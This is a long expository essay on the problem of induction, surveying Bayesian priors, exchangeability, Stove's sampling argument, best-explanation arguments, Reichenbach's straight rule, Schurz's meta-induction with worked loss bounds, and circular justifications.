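People who agree to express ignorance as a prior over proportions can still choose different priors. Statisticians often use one proposed by Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to proportions near 0 and 1 than Laplace's does. After ten white balls in ten draws, the probability that the next ball is white is about 0.95 under Jeffreys's prior and about 0.92 under Laplace's. The gap is small, but Martin and colleagues reasonably ask why two priors meant to express ignorance should disagree.

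Another argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Roger White, is that induction fails only if the world is arranged in a very specific way, and that such arrangements are a small fraction of the possible ones. The first column of the table makes this hard to defend. The No-Free-Lunch theorems in machine learning show that, if all sequences of future events are equally probable, no method of prediction can be expected to do better than guessing.

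The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that there are objective logical relations between evidence and conclusions, which determine how strongly anyone with that evidence should believe the conclusion. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey replied that there did not seem to be any such relations. Most Bayesians have since sided with Ramsey. They treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief and permit any prior that obeys the rules of probability.

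Different priors often lead to similar conclusions once there is enough evidence, but Popper pointed out a case in which this cannot happen. Suppose one hypothesis is that bread always nourishes, and another is that it nourishes until midnight tonight and poisons people afterwards. Each implies that every loaf so far has nourished, so P(E | H) is 1 for both. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both priors by the same number, and the ratio between them stays the same however many loaves people have eaten. Tomorrow's breakfast will separate the two hypotheses, but for someone deciding beforehand whether to eat it, a preference for the first depends entirely on their prior. Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word that fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does, raises the same difficulty.

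Popper also argued, with David Miller in 1983, that evidence never gives inductive support. Any hypothesis *h* is equivalent to the conjunction of "*h* or *x*" and "*h* or not *x*", where *x* is the evidence. The first part follows from *x*. Popper and Miller took the second part to be what goes beyond the evidence, and proved that learning *x* can never raise its probability. In Laplace's column, if *h* is "both balls are white" and *x* is "the first ball is white", learning *x* raises the probability of *h* from 1/3 to 2/3 but lowers that of "*h* or not *x*" from 5/6 to 2/3.

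The arithmetic is right, but it is odd to treat "*h* or not *x*" as the part of *h* that concerns unobserved things, since it is partly about the first ball. The claim that the second ball is white is entirely about a ball nobody has drawn, and its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This is the kind of support the woman was hoping for, but she still lacks a justification for the prior that produces it.

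### Exchangeability and Carnap's rules

An urn has a fixed proportion of white balls, but it is unclear what corresponds to this proportion for bread or sunrises. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that people can often do without such a proportion. A person regards observations as exchangeable if the probability she gives a sequence depends only on how many observations of each kind it contains, not on their order. For example, she considers a white ball followed by a black one as probable as a black one followed by a white one.

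De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of observations as exchangeable must assign them the same probabilities as someone drawing from an urn of unknown composition who has some prior over its proportions. So the woman only needs to think that the order of the loaves makes no difference to their probability, without believing that nature draws them from a hidden urn.

This still does not determine her prior. The first column of the table satisfies de Finetti's condition if the draws go on for ever, because it is the prior of someone certain that exactly half the balls are white. Someone with that prior will attribute any run of white balls to luck.

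Exchangeability is also a substantial assumption. If the order of all the loaves does not affect the probabilities, it does not matter which loaves are past and which are future. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that this is a natural way to make Hume's Uniformity Principle precise. Someone who suspects that bread will turn poisonous at midnight does not regard the loaves as exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem gives her no reason to. Often people should not assume exchangeability. Wet days tend to come together, for instance, so a week's weather is more probable in some orders than in others. Mathematicians have developed weaker forms of exchangeability for such cases, but choosing between them seems to require knowing something about the weather.

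The German-American philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to build a logic of induction by laying down axioms for the probabilities of observations themselves. One such axiom came from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, who proposed that the probability that the next observation will be of a certain type depends only on how many observations there have been and how many were of that type. With three or more types, this leads to a whole family of rules. If *Nᵢ* of *N* observations were of type *i*, and there are *t* types, the probability that the next will be of type *i* is

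(*Nᵢ* + *k*)/(*N* + *kt*)

for some positive number *k*. With two types and *k* = 1, this is Laplace's rule. Larger values of *k* make a person slower to learn, as these probabilities for another white ball show:

| Value of *k* | 1 white in 1 draw | 90 in 100 | 90,000 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.502 | 0.633 | 0.899 |
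| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.892 |

Everyone who uses one of these rules eventually comes close to the observed frequency, but the choice of *k* still matters because people rarely have 100,000 observations of the thing they want to predict. Their eventual agreement also depends on their all using a rule from this family. Someone who thinks all sequences equally probable also satisfies Johnson's axiom, but her rule is the limit of the family as *k* goes to infinity, and she never learns from observations. Someone who expects a change at midnight does not regard the observations as exchangeable, so none of these rules describes her.

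Carnap wrote in *Inductive Logic and Science* that inductive logic "merely intends to explicate" common ways of inductive reasoning. A precise account of how people reason is useful, but it does not provide the justification that the sceptic asked for.

### Whether most samples are good ones

The American philosopher Donald Williams thought he could do better without any priors. In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), he warned that the news that science has no foundation "will slowly shatter civilized life and thought". The Australian philosopher David Stove improved his argument in 1986. It runs roughly as follows:

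1. Most large samples match the population they come from, in that they contain roughly the same proportion of any given kind of thing.
2. This is a large sample.
3. So this sample probably matches its population.
4. So the proportion in the population is probably close to the proportion in this sample.

The first step is a mathematical truth about samples of 250,000 things from a larger finite population. Whatever the population's size and makeup, at least 99 per cent of the possible samples have a proportion of, say, black ravens within 0.01 of the population's. The proof squares the gap between each sample's proportion and the population's. The average of these squares is at most 1/(4 × 250,000), or one millionth. If more than one sample in a hundred were off by 0.01 or more, those samples alone would push the average above one millionth.

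To reach the third step, Williams used the statistical syllogism. For example, if 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, it is 99 per cent probable that a ball taken from it will be red. In *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, Campbell and Franklin (2004) say they think the argument is sound. They compare taking a sample to reaching into an enormous barrel that contains every possible sample. Nearly all of these samples match the population, so the one taken out probably will too.

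Critics objected that Stove's argument works only if every sample is equally likely to be drawn. Marcus Giaquinto imagined that most ravens are white but live in remote places where hardly anyone sees them. Most possible samples would then contain many white ravens, but the samples people actually collect would not. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, likewise argued that Stove relied on an unstated assumption about randomness.

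Campbell and Franklin reply that it is enough to have no reason to think the sample is biased. A dog that fetches a ball from the barrel might have been trained to avoid red ones, but someone with no grounds for suspecting this should still expect a red ball. They also point out that the critics themselves have to use the statistical syllogism. Someone with a random sample reasons that most random samples match their populations, that this is a random sample, and that it therefore probably matches. Campbell and Franklin see no reason to accept that inference but reject the same one without the word "random".

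A lottery machine gives people a positive reason to think that each sample is equally likely. Without such a reason, they have only the Principle of Indifference. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* develops this objection with a philosopher who lands on a newly discovered planet and collects 250,000 birds. If she is indifferent between all the possible samples, hers is 99 per cent likely to be representative. But she could also be indifferent about whether a demon is feeding her unrepresentative birds, and then her sample has at most an even chance of being representative. Nobody takes the demon seriously, but she needs a reason to apply the principle to the samples and not to the demon.

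The paper also shows that the argument could apply to the future, although some critics concluded that it never could because nobody can sample tomorrow's loaves today. Suppose that a tube contains 99 white balls and one black one, in a row, and that someone has chosen the black ball's place by lot. A person who can reach only the end ball can still be 99 per cent confident that it is white. Similarly, samples from the past could be good evidence about the future if something like a lottery had settled where the unrepresentative samples lie, but it is hard to find a reason to believe that this happened.

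Another weakness is the step from "most samples match the population" to "this sample probably matches" once people know what is in the sample. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished a method that is usually right from a conclusion that is credible on a particular occasion. Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 urns. In one of them every ball is white, and in the rest exactly half are. Someone picks an urn at random, draws ten balls, replacing each one before drawing the next, and concludes that the proportion of white balls in the urn is within 30 percentage points of the proportion in the sample. If she does this repeatedly, she will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

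One day she draws ten white balls. A half-white urn gives this result only once in 1,024 times, but such urns are so common that there is still a 91 per cent chance that she has one. So her method, though nearly always right, is probably wrong this time.

Campbell and Franklin could rightly say that she should not use the method here, because she knows what is in the warehouse. But someone who knew nothing about the warehouse would still need some view of how common each kind of urn was before she could say how far to trust a sample of ten white balls. If she says 98 per cent, she is assuming that the colours she drew have no bearing on whether her sample is representative. That is an assumption about priors, so Williams and Stove still rely on them.

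### Laws as the best explanation

Armstrong, BonJour and the British philosopher John Foster argued that it is rational a priori to believe the best explanation of what one has observed. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, for example, hardly anyone will attribute this to chance, because a biased coin explains it much better. Similarly, they argued that the best explanation of why bread has always nourished people is a law of nature. Such a law applies to all bread, so one can deduce from it that the next loaf will nourish people too.

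David Armstrong holds that a law is a connection between properties that makes things with one property have the other, not just a regularity. He needs this for the argument to work. As a regularity, "all bread nourishes" means only that observed bread nourishes and unobserved bread does too. The first half is the fact that needs explaining, and the second half cannot explain it. A law that being bread makes things nourishing would explain why every observed loaf has nourished people.

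In *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, Beebee (2011) accepts for the sake of argument that there are necessary connections and that people should believe the best explanation. But she argues that the fact to explain is only that bread has nourished people up to now, and a connection that has held *so far* would explain this equally well without implying anything about tomorrow.

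Beebee asks why a necessary connection could not be temporary, given that Armstrong thought laws could have been different. She imagines a god who glues two properties together and removes the glue after a few billion years. Armstrong himself allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws.

A better objection is that temporary laws are arbitrary. Foster found a law restricted to some period "inherently more puzzling" than one that holds for all time, because there seems to be no reason why one moment should matter so much. Beebee answers that her explanation mentions no particular moment. A striker's injury can be a good explanation of why a football team has been losing, even though it leaves open when he will be back. She adds that people find temporary laws puzzling because they already expect regularities to continue, which is the expectation the sceptic asks them to justify.

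Beebee's "so far" explanation is compatible with a permanent law, which would also have held so far. To predict whether bread will nourish us tomorrow, we have to compare a permanent law with one that lapses tonight. Foster has a point that a law might lapse at any of endlessly many times, so it would be strange to put much weight on tonight. But both laws imply that every loaf so far has nourished people, so past loaves are not evidence for one over the other. If Foster is right to prefer the permanent law, it must be more probable a priori, and the only argument he has given the sceptic for that is that it seems less mysterious.

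It is also unclear whether inference to the best explanation is secure enough to support induction. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that ordinary induction was a special case of it. If so, someone who doubts one will doubt the other. Armstrong defended inference to the best explanation as "part of what it is to be rational". Strawson had said much the same about induction, and BonJour's objection to him, that people want to know whether beliefs formed in this way are likely to be true, applies here too.

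### Updating as a logic that needs premises

Colin Howson responded differently to the trouble with priors, comparing induction with deduction in *Hume's Problem* (2000). Logic determines what follows from the premises of a deduction, but nobody expects it to establish the premises themselves. Howson thought that a logic of induction should work the same way, with a person's priors as the premises, conditionalising as the rule of inference, and her new degrees of belief as the conclusion. He wrote that "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out" (quoted in de Canson, *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem*, 2025).

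Howson therefore accepted Hume's conclusion that observations alone cannot justify a belief about the next loaf, but denied that this makes inductive reasoning unsound. He held that priors are "not justified in any absolute sense" and do not need to be. Other philosophers have complained that this leaves the original question unanswered. Marc Lange pointed out that even if rationality obliges people to conditionalise, their conclusions depend on the priors they start with. Someone who begins by thinking all sequences of outcomes equally probable can conditionalise correctly all her life without past loaves ever changing her expectations about the next one.

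De Canson thinks that this complaint misses Howson's aim. She defends him with an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that people start an inquiry with whatever beliefs their lives have given them, including their prejudices, and need a reason only to change them. So there may be nothing to say about a person's priors except what caused them, and justification concerns only how she then revises them.

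De Canson then argues that the defence fails. Conditionalising means changing one's beliefs no more than the new evidence requires. For example, if someone's degree of belief that a die shows a six, given that it shows an even number, is one third, then on learning that the number is even they should believe to degree one third that it is a six. But if their prior beliefs were mere prejudices, there is no obvious reason to stay as close to them as possible. Telling them that they ought to do so amounts to endorsing those prejudices. De Canson concludes that nobody can justify conditionalising as a rule of inference without also justifying the priors.

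The rule can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, someone who has certain priors and learns E ought to adopt particular new beliefs. On the wide reading, they ought not to combine those priors and that evidence with any other new beliefs, but if they do, the fault may lie in the priors. De Canson argues that Howson needs the narrow reading, because only that version can direct anyone to a conclusion.

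This seems right, and the comparison with deduction weakens Howson's position. Someone who believes that all bread is poisonous and that this is bread is not obliged to believe that this is poisonous, since she might do better to give up the first belief. Logic rules out holding both beliefs while denying the conclusion, which corresponds to the wide reading. So if induction is like deduction, conditionalising keeps a person's beliefs consistent but cannot establish what she should expect from the next loaf.

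De Canson sees two ways forward for Bayesians. They can keep conditionalising and look for a justification of priors, which most of them have given up hope of finding. Or they can keep Howson's focus on how people should change their beliefs but drop conditionalising as the rule. Ramsey took the second course. He thought people should judge habits of reasoning by whether they lead to beliefs that are mostly true, or true more often than those other habits would produce. He recommended matching degrees of belief to observed frequencies. But people can judge a habit only by its past record, and Hume would ask why that record should continue.

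## Defending induction as the best available method

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach conceded in 1938 that nobody can answer Hume's question of why a method that has worked should keep working. He argued that people should use induction anyway, because it will succeed if any method can. He compared people who rely on induction to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else will. Salmon acknowledges in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that most other philosophers found the argument unpersuasive. *In defence of science* (Briesen, 2026) argues that it can be repaired in two ways.

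### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach thought that induction aims to find limiting frequencies. In an example of Briesen's, 800 of 1,000 people who ate a death cap, a poisonous mushroom, died of it. The observed frequency is 0.8, and it will change as more cases come in. It has a limit if there is some number such that, for any margin, however small, the frequency eventually comes within that margin of the number and stays there. Reichenbach's rule, which philosophers now call the straight rule, is to estimate the limit as the frequency observed so far and to revise the estimate with each new case.

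His argument runs:

1. Either the frequency has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has one, the straight rule will eventually give estimates as close to it as anyone likes.
3. If it has none, no method can find it.
4. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

Step 2 requires no assumption about nature, because it only spells out what "limit" means.

The argument works for finding the limit of a frequency, but people also want to predict events, and they can sometimes do that when the frequency has no limit. Suppose loaves come in runs: one good, two bad, four good, eight bad, and so on. The frequency of good loaves swings between about one third and two thirds forever, yet anyone who spotted the pattern could predict every loaf. A clairvoyant could predict every loaf even if there were no pattern. Critics raised this objection as early as 1936.

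Reichenbach replied that someone using induction would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue. This is true, but the straight rule would then lead her to expect both the usual proportion of good loaves, based on past loaves, and whatever the clairvoyant predicts, based on the clairvoyant's record. Reichenbach never explained how to combine these two expectations.

Countless other rules also converge to the limit whenever there is one. Someone could add 1/*n* to the observed frequency after *n* cases, or estimate zero for the first million cases and use the observed frequency after that. Any estimate a person might make today follows from some rule of this kind. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is simpler and, he thought, less risky.

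In *On Vindicating Induction*, Salmon tried to exclude rivals to the straight rule by requiring, among other things, that an estimate should not depend on the language people use. Laplace's rule fails this test. After one white ball, it gives a probability of 2/3 for another if people distinguish only white from black, but 1/2 if they also distinguish grey. The straight rule gives 1 in both cases. But the straight rule applies to "grue" as readily as to "green", so Salmon had to restrict the terms that people may use with it, and a sceptic can ask what justifies the restriction.

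Even without these rivals, the guarantee would not help anyone decide whether to eat the next loaf of bread, because a million good loaves in a row are compatible with a limiting frequency of zero. Briesen thinks this reflects the open-endedness of science and is no reason to give up the rule. He worries more about people who suspend judgement. If no method works, someone who makes no predictions does better than someone who uses induction, because she avoids many false beliefs. He replies that people have to make predictions to survive, and he accepts that this is a practical reason and not one that concerns truth alone.

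Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* describes formal learning theory as a fusion of Reichenbach's standards of success with logic and the theory of computation. The theory offers a way to compare methods that all eventually reach the truth, by counting how often each may have to change its answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether all bread nourishes. If she answers "yes" until she meets a bad loaf and "no" from then on, she will end up right in every possible world and change her answer at most once. If she starts with "no" although every loaf so far has been good, she may have to change it twice, because she must switch to "yes" at some point in case all bread does nourish, and a bad loaf could still turn up after that. This gives her a reason to generalise from good loaves without assuming the Uniformity Principle. But she will never know that she has reached her final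 answer, and the count depends on which possible worlds she considers.

### Weighting methods by their records

Reichenbach's remark about clairvoyants suggests applying induction to methods of prediction as well as to loaves. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, has developed this idea since 2008 under the name of meta-induction. He uses results from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice, which Sterkenburg (2019) evaluates in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. The algorithm that Schurz (2024) sets out in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* works like this:

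1. List the methods whose predictions you can find out, whether or not you understand them, and give each the same weight.
2. Before each event, collect a prediction between 0 and 1 from each method, and predict their weighted average.
3. After the event, score each method's loss, for example as the distance between its prediction and what happened.
4. Multiply each method's weight by e^(−*η* × loss), where *η* is a positive number that sets how harshly you punish mistakes.
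5. Repeat for the next event.

Suppose Ann and Ben predict whether the next loaf of bread will nourish. Ann uses a simple form of induction and always predicts that it will be like the last one. Ben always predicts the opposite. A woman who has just eaten one nourishing loaf halves the weight she gives to a person's predictions each time that person is wrong.

Ann says 1 and Ben says 0, so the woman's first prediction is 0.5. The loaf is good, so the woman halves Ben's weight. Her next prediction is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and the one after that is 0.8. After ten good loaves, Ann has nearly all the weight. Then bad and good loaves start to alternate, so Ben is right every time.

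| After loaf | Ann's total loss | Ben's total loss | The woman's total loss | Ann's share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.26 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10.50 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 11.76 | 0.001 |

The woman does badly for a while after the change because Ann's good record misleads her. But by loaf 20, Ann and Ben have equal records, and she then moves quickly towards Ben. However long the loaves keep alternating, she will never be more than 1.77 behind him in total.

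She could have done even better here by copying whoever was right last time. But Briesen shows that this policy can fail completely. If the loaves run good, bad, bad, good, good, bad, bad and so on, Ann and Ben take turns at being right. Someone who copies the last winner is then wrong about every loaf after the first, although Ann and Ben are each right half the time. The weighted average avoids this because the woman never relies wholly on either of them.

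Halving the weights is too large a cut for this series, though. She loses 0.5 and 0.67 alternately, averaging about 0.58 a loaf, and never closes the gap with Ann and Ben, who each lose 0.5. The more predictions she expects to make, the less she should reduce a weight for each mistake.

### How far behind she can fall

A short proof shows how to choose *η*. Suppose there are *K* methods, each with a starting weight of 1, and *n* rounds. Let *L* be the woman's total loss and *L\** the best method's.

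After *n* rounds, the best method alone has a weight of e^(−*ηL\**), so the total weight is at least that. There is also an upper limit on the total. The methods together started with a weight of *K*, and whenever the woman loses a lot, the methods with most of the weight must have lost a lot too, so the total shrinks. More exactly, in a round in which she loses *ℓ*, it falls to at most e^(−*ηℓ* + *η*²/8) of what it was. After *n* rounds it is therefore at most *K*e^(−*ηL* + *nη*²/8). Comparing the two limits gives

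*L* − *L\** ≤ (ln *K*)/*η* + *nη*/8.

The right-hand side has its minimum value, √(*n* ln *K*/2), when *η* = √(8 ln *K*/*n*). With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.136, so a method loses about 13 per cent of its weight in a round when it is completely wrong. The woman's total loss can exceed the best method's by at most 33.9, or about 0.034 a round.

She can use this value of *η* only if she knows in advance how many predictions she will make. Schurz gives a looser bound for the case where she adjusts *η* as she goes. An older version of meta-induction does without *η*. It weights each method by how far its total loss is below her own, and ignores methods that have done worse than she has. Sterkenburg reports a bound for this version too. The table shows the most by which her average loss per round can exceed the best method's after 1,000 rounds.

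| Way of weighting | Bound | 10 methods | 1,000 methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By how far each method has outdone her | √(*K*/*n*) | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Exponential, adjusting *η* as she goes | 1.77√(ln *K*/*n*) | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| Exponential, with 1,000 rounds known in advance | √(ln *K*/2*n*) | 0.034 | 0.059 |

All three bounds shrink towards zero as the rounds go on, so in the long run no method in the pool does better than the weighted average.

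Suppose that each method states probabilities, and that its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that with *η* = 1, the weights are the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to the methods if they start out equally probable. The woman's total loss then never exceeds the best method's by more than ln *K*, which is about 2.3 for ten methods, however many predictions she makes.

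The theorem assumes nothing about the events. Bread may turn poisonous, the ranking of the methods may keep changing forever, and an enemy who knows the woman's algorithm may choose the loaves to thwart her. But it assumes that she has a finite number of methods to compare, that she can find out their predictions and remember how well they did, and that losses lie between 0 and 1. The loss must also be convex, which means that the loss from predicting the average of two numbers is never greater than the average of the losses from predicting each one.

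The forecaster also has to be free to give in-between predictions. If she must answer "good" or "bad", an opponent who chooses the outcomes can make her wrong every time, while one of the two policies "always say good" and "always say bad" must be right at least half the time. Schurz has extended the result to these two-answer cases by considering a group of forecasters who split their answers in proportion to the weights, so that the guarantee applies to the group's average success. He has also extended it to pools of methods that grow over time, partly in response to critics who objected that people keep inventing new methods.

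The woman succeeds only relative to the methods in her pool, so if they are all useless, her predictions will be useless too. She also has to rely on arithmetic, deduction and her memory, so the theorem doesn't help someone who doubts all reasoning. Pettigrew (2024), in *Gerhard Schurz’s Optimality Justifications*, reports that Schurz hopes to defend classical logic by showing that it is also optimal.

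### Why the no-free-lunch theorems do not refute this

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, show that no method can be expected to beat guessing if all series of events are equally probable, so they may seem to rule out a best method.

If the woman predicts 0.7 in that case, for example, she is equally likely to lose 0.3 or 0.7, so her expected loss is 0.5. Every other prediction has the same expected loss, so meta-induction does exactly as well as guessing when averaged over all series.

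This is compatible with the theorem, which compares the woman with the best method on each series separately. Suppose she follows Ann and Ben for 1,000 loaves. They always disagree, so the better of them is right at least half the time, and she loses at most about 0.519 a loaf on any series. If all the loaves are good, she loses only about 0.01 a loaf. She does much better than 0.5 on a few regular series and slightly worse on many irregular ones, and her average over all series is still 0.5.

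Someone who thinks that all series are equally probable will expect neither to gain nor to lose by using meta-induction. Anyone who gives more weight to regular series has a reason to use it. Wolpert has claimed that Schurz's approach tacitly favours a prior like Laplace's, on which all frequencies are equally probable. Schurz (2023) denies this in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, saying that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. He is right about his optimality theorem, which holds for every series and so does not depend on how probable each one is.

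### From the record of induction to the next loaf

The theorem does not show that the woman should trust Ann more than Ben. If bread had always alternated between good and bad, meta-induction would favour Ben. So Schurz also observes that ordinary induction, which predicts events directly from past events, has so far been more successful than clairvoyance, guessing and its other rivals. Someone who weights methods by their records will therefore rely mainly on ordinary induction.

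He argues that this avoids Hume's circle, because the theorem gives people a reason to favour methods with good records without assuming that those methods will go on succeeding. Pettigrew points out that the conclusion covers only fields in which induction has done well.

Sterkenburg points out that a method can have more weight than any other without determining the prediction. If ordinary induction has 30 per cent of the weight and seventy rivals have 1 per cent each, the rivals can together outweigh it. So to determine the prediction, induction needs to have been *much* more successful than its rivals. But the lead need not be enormous. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, induction gets about 99 per cent of the weight if its total loss is 50 lower than that of each rival. For yes-or-no predictions, this means being right five percentage points more often.

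Sterkenburg's main reservation is that the argument justifies following induction only for now. If bread starts to alternate tomorrow, the weighted average will eventually stop tracking Ann's predictions, so nobody has shown that people should always follow her. He still thinks that justifying science over its rivals today would be an important result.

Schurz replies that scientific theories are also justified only by the evidence so far, and that later evidence can overturn them. But he takes seriously the worry that his argument covers only the next event, when people also want to predict the distant future. He therefore proposes testing methods on events far apart in time. The events can be in the past, as long as nobody used knowledge of them to design the methods. For example, scientists could test a method for predicting ice ages, which recur about every 100,000 years. If the weighted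 average treats the order of events as irrelevant in many varied tests, Schurz thinks people are justified in believing that the events are exchangeable, and so in expecting the same of distant ones. He accepts that this does not establish laws that hold forever.

A person can also use a method without believing its predictions. As Schurz says, the best available way to predict rain may be barely better than guessing, and then a sensible person will use it when she has to and otherwise keep an open mind. But he argues that the woman cannot keep an open mind about a loaf, because by eating it or leaving it she acts as if it had some probability of nourishing her. It is then rational for her to adopt the probability that meta-induction recommends. This gives her a good reason to eat the loaf, but a sceptic can accept that and still deny that she knows it will nourish her.

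Leah Henderson objected in 2023 that justifying meta-induction does not justify ordinary induction, even for predicting the next case. The argument from one to the other seems to assume that if one method is justified, so is any method that gives nearly the same prediction. But a coin toss may happen to agree with careful scientific reasoning, and this does not justify tossing coins. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agrees that this assumption is too strong but says his argument needs only a much weaker one.

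The coin agrees with the scientist by luck, but meta-induction agrees with ordinary induction because it gives ordinary induction most of the weight. So someone who relies on induction because she has compared its record with its rivals' seems to be following meta-induction in a simplified form. This defence does not cover someone who makes the same prediction out of habit, since the record of induction is not her reason for it.

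A more serious difficulty is deciding which methods belong in the pool. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, first asks how anyone can tell which method is induction, since people must identify it before they can check its record. Sterkenburg had suggested identifying it with the scientific method, which most people can tell apart from horoscopes without an exact definition. This may be enough for comparing science with astrology, but it does not help with Bakshi's other problem, which concerns methods that have agreed with induction until now.

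One such method predicts that all bread will be poisonous from tomorrow. Its record is as good as induction's, so meta-induction gives it the same weight. Bakshi concludes that people are justified at most in following *some* method with that record, which might not be induction.

How much this matters depends on the pool. Suppose it contains ordinary induction and 1,000 methods that each predict bread will become permanently poisonous, each starting on a different one of the next 1,000 days. Only one of the 1,001 methods predicts a bad loaf tomorrow, so the woman's prediction is about 0.999. Now suppose the pool contains a method for every possible series of good and bad loaves over the next ten days. All 1,024 methods have perfect records, and half predict a bad loaf tomorrow, so her prediction is 0.5. Choosing the pool has the same effect here as choosing a prior.

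Schurz would exclude such methods because they are more complex than ordinary induction, meaning that the shortest computer program for them is longer. Bakshi replies that excluding a method amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which assumes that it will not turn out to be the best. Schurz hoped to avoid such assumptions about the world.

The method that predicts a sudden change in nature tomorrow has not failed yet, although people have often predicted such changes and have nearly always been wrong. To count those failures against it, the woman has to group it with the earlier predictions, and she could equally group it with ordinary induction, which has always made the same predictions. Schurz could say that people can keep track of only a few methods. This is a good practical reason to have a small pool, but it gives her no reason to leave out this particular method, which is easy to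 state and follow.

### Applying Reichenbach's rule to methods

Briesen thinks that Reichenbach's argument can be repaired without weighted averages. Instead of combining predictions about loaves, people can apply the straight rule to the records of methods. He counts a method as reliable if its predictions are right more than, say, 80 per cent of the time in the long run. Reichenbach's argument then becomes:

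1. Either some method is reliable or none is.
2. If one is, the straight rule will eventually identify it from its record.
3. If none is, no procedure can find a reliable method.
4. So the straight rule finds reliable methods if any procedure does.

Clairvoyants are no longer a problem, because the straight rule will eventually pick out a reliable clairvoyant by her good record. Like Schurz, Briesen adds that scientific methods have the best record so far.

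He thinks his argument has several advantages over meta-induction. It applies to methods for finding general laws as well as those for predicting the next event, and it does not require numerical predictions. It also lets scientists keep using their own methods. He asks why they would not switch to weighted averages if these were the best way to predict events. He hopes that a simpler argument will persuade more people who distrust science.

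His definition of reliability excludes a method whose success rate stays between 81 and 99 per cent for ever without settling on a limit, although anyone would be glad to have such a method. He suggests either accepting this odd result or allowing a looser kind of limit.

The main weakness, as Briesen admits, is that his version is still open to the objections about the long run and rival rules. Someone could credit astrologers with a success rate of 95 per cent until they had made a million forecasts, and only then switch to the observed rate. She too would eventually identify every reliable method, but she would recommend astrology today. Briesen hopes the greater simplicity of the straight rule is a reason to prefer it. Schurz has a better answer, because his bounds apply after any number of predictions. If scientists were right much more often than astrologers, she would soon fall behind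 the scientists by more than those bounds.

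## Whether reasoning may be used to support itself

Reichenbach and Schurz concede that nobody can show induction to be reliable. Other philosophers think we can show this if we are allowed to use induction to do it. Hume dismissed such arguments as circular, and Reid made the same complaint about all our faculties. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), Reid compared using reasoning to prove that reason is trustworthy to asking a man whether he is honest, a question to which an honest man and a liar would both answer yes.

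In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the American philosopher William Alston examines how far this problem extends by imagining a test of whether sense perception is reliable. Someone believes that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and the obvious way to check is to go and look. If they used a camera instead, somebody would still have to look at the photographs. Even if ecology were so advanced that people could calculate where the goldfinch must have been, they would have built that science on observations.

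Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. Nobody can, by definition, show a basic source to be reliable without relying on it. The more interesting claim is that people have basic sources. Alston thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, deduction and induction are all basic, but he did not claim to have proved it. He left open, for example, whether someone might defend perception by a priori reasoning, as Descartes tried to.

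### Circular premises and circular rules

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. "Induction is reliable, so induction is reliable" is a valid deduction, but nobody could learn from it whether induction is reliable. An argument is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to support the reliability of that same rule. "Induction has worked, so it will work" is an example. Spelled out, it says:

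1. Most inductions that people have made from true premises have had true conclusions.
2. So most inductions from true premises, including future ones, have true conclusions.

The conclusion is not among the premises, but getting to it takes an induction.

Alston's argument for perception is circular in a slightly different way. He imagines listing a large number of perceptual beliefs, finding that 97 per cent of them were true, and concluding that perception is reliable. The premises depend on perception, because someone had to look to find out which beliefs were true. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The record of induction, by contrast, can be checked without using induction. A woman who expected a loaf to nourish her, and then ate it, did not need induction to find out that she was right. She needs induction only to infer future successes from past ones.

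### Why a reliable rule might be enough

Hume's charge of circularity applies to this last step. The American philosopher James van Cleve answered it in 1984 by appealing to reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable method, one that yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows that the method is reliable. So if induction is in fact reliable, someone who reasons inductively from its past successes is justified in believing that it is reliable, even if she did not know this beforehand.

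The British philosopher David Papineau defends reliabilism in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism* (1993) by asking why people want knowledge and not just true beliefs, and he takes his answer from Bernard Williams. A person cannot get rid of her false beliefs by looking through all her beliefs, because to hold a belief is to think it true. To avoid error, she has to make sure her beliefs come from processes that generally produce true ones. Papineau concludes that knowledge is true belief that comes from such a process. Certainty is unnecessary, since a process that would mislead people in some other possible world may still be reliable in this one. But a lucky run of true beliefs is not enough, because an enquirer cannot foresee exactly where she will use a method, so she needs one that would work in any situation she might, for all she knows, end up in.

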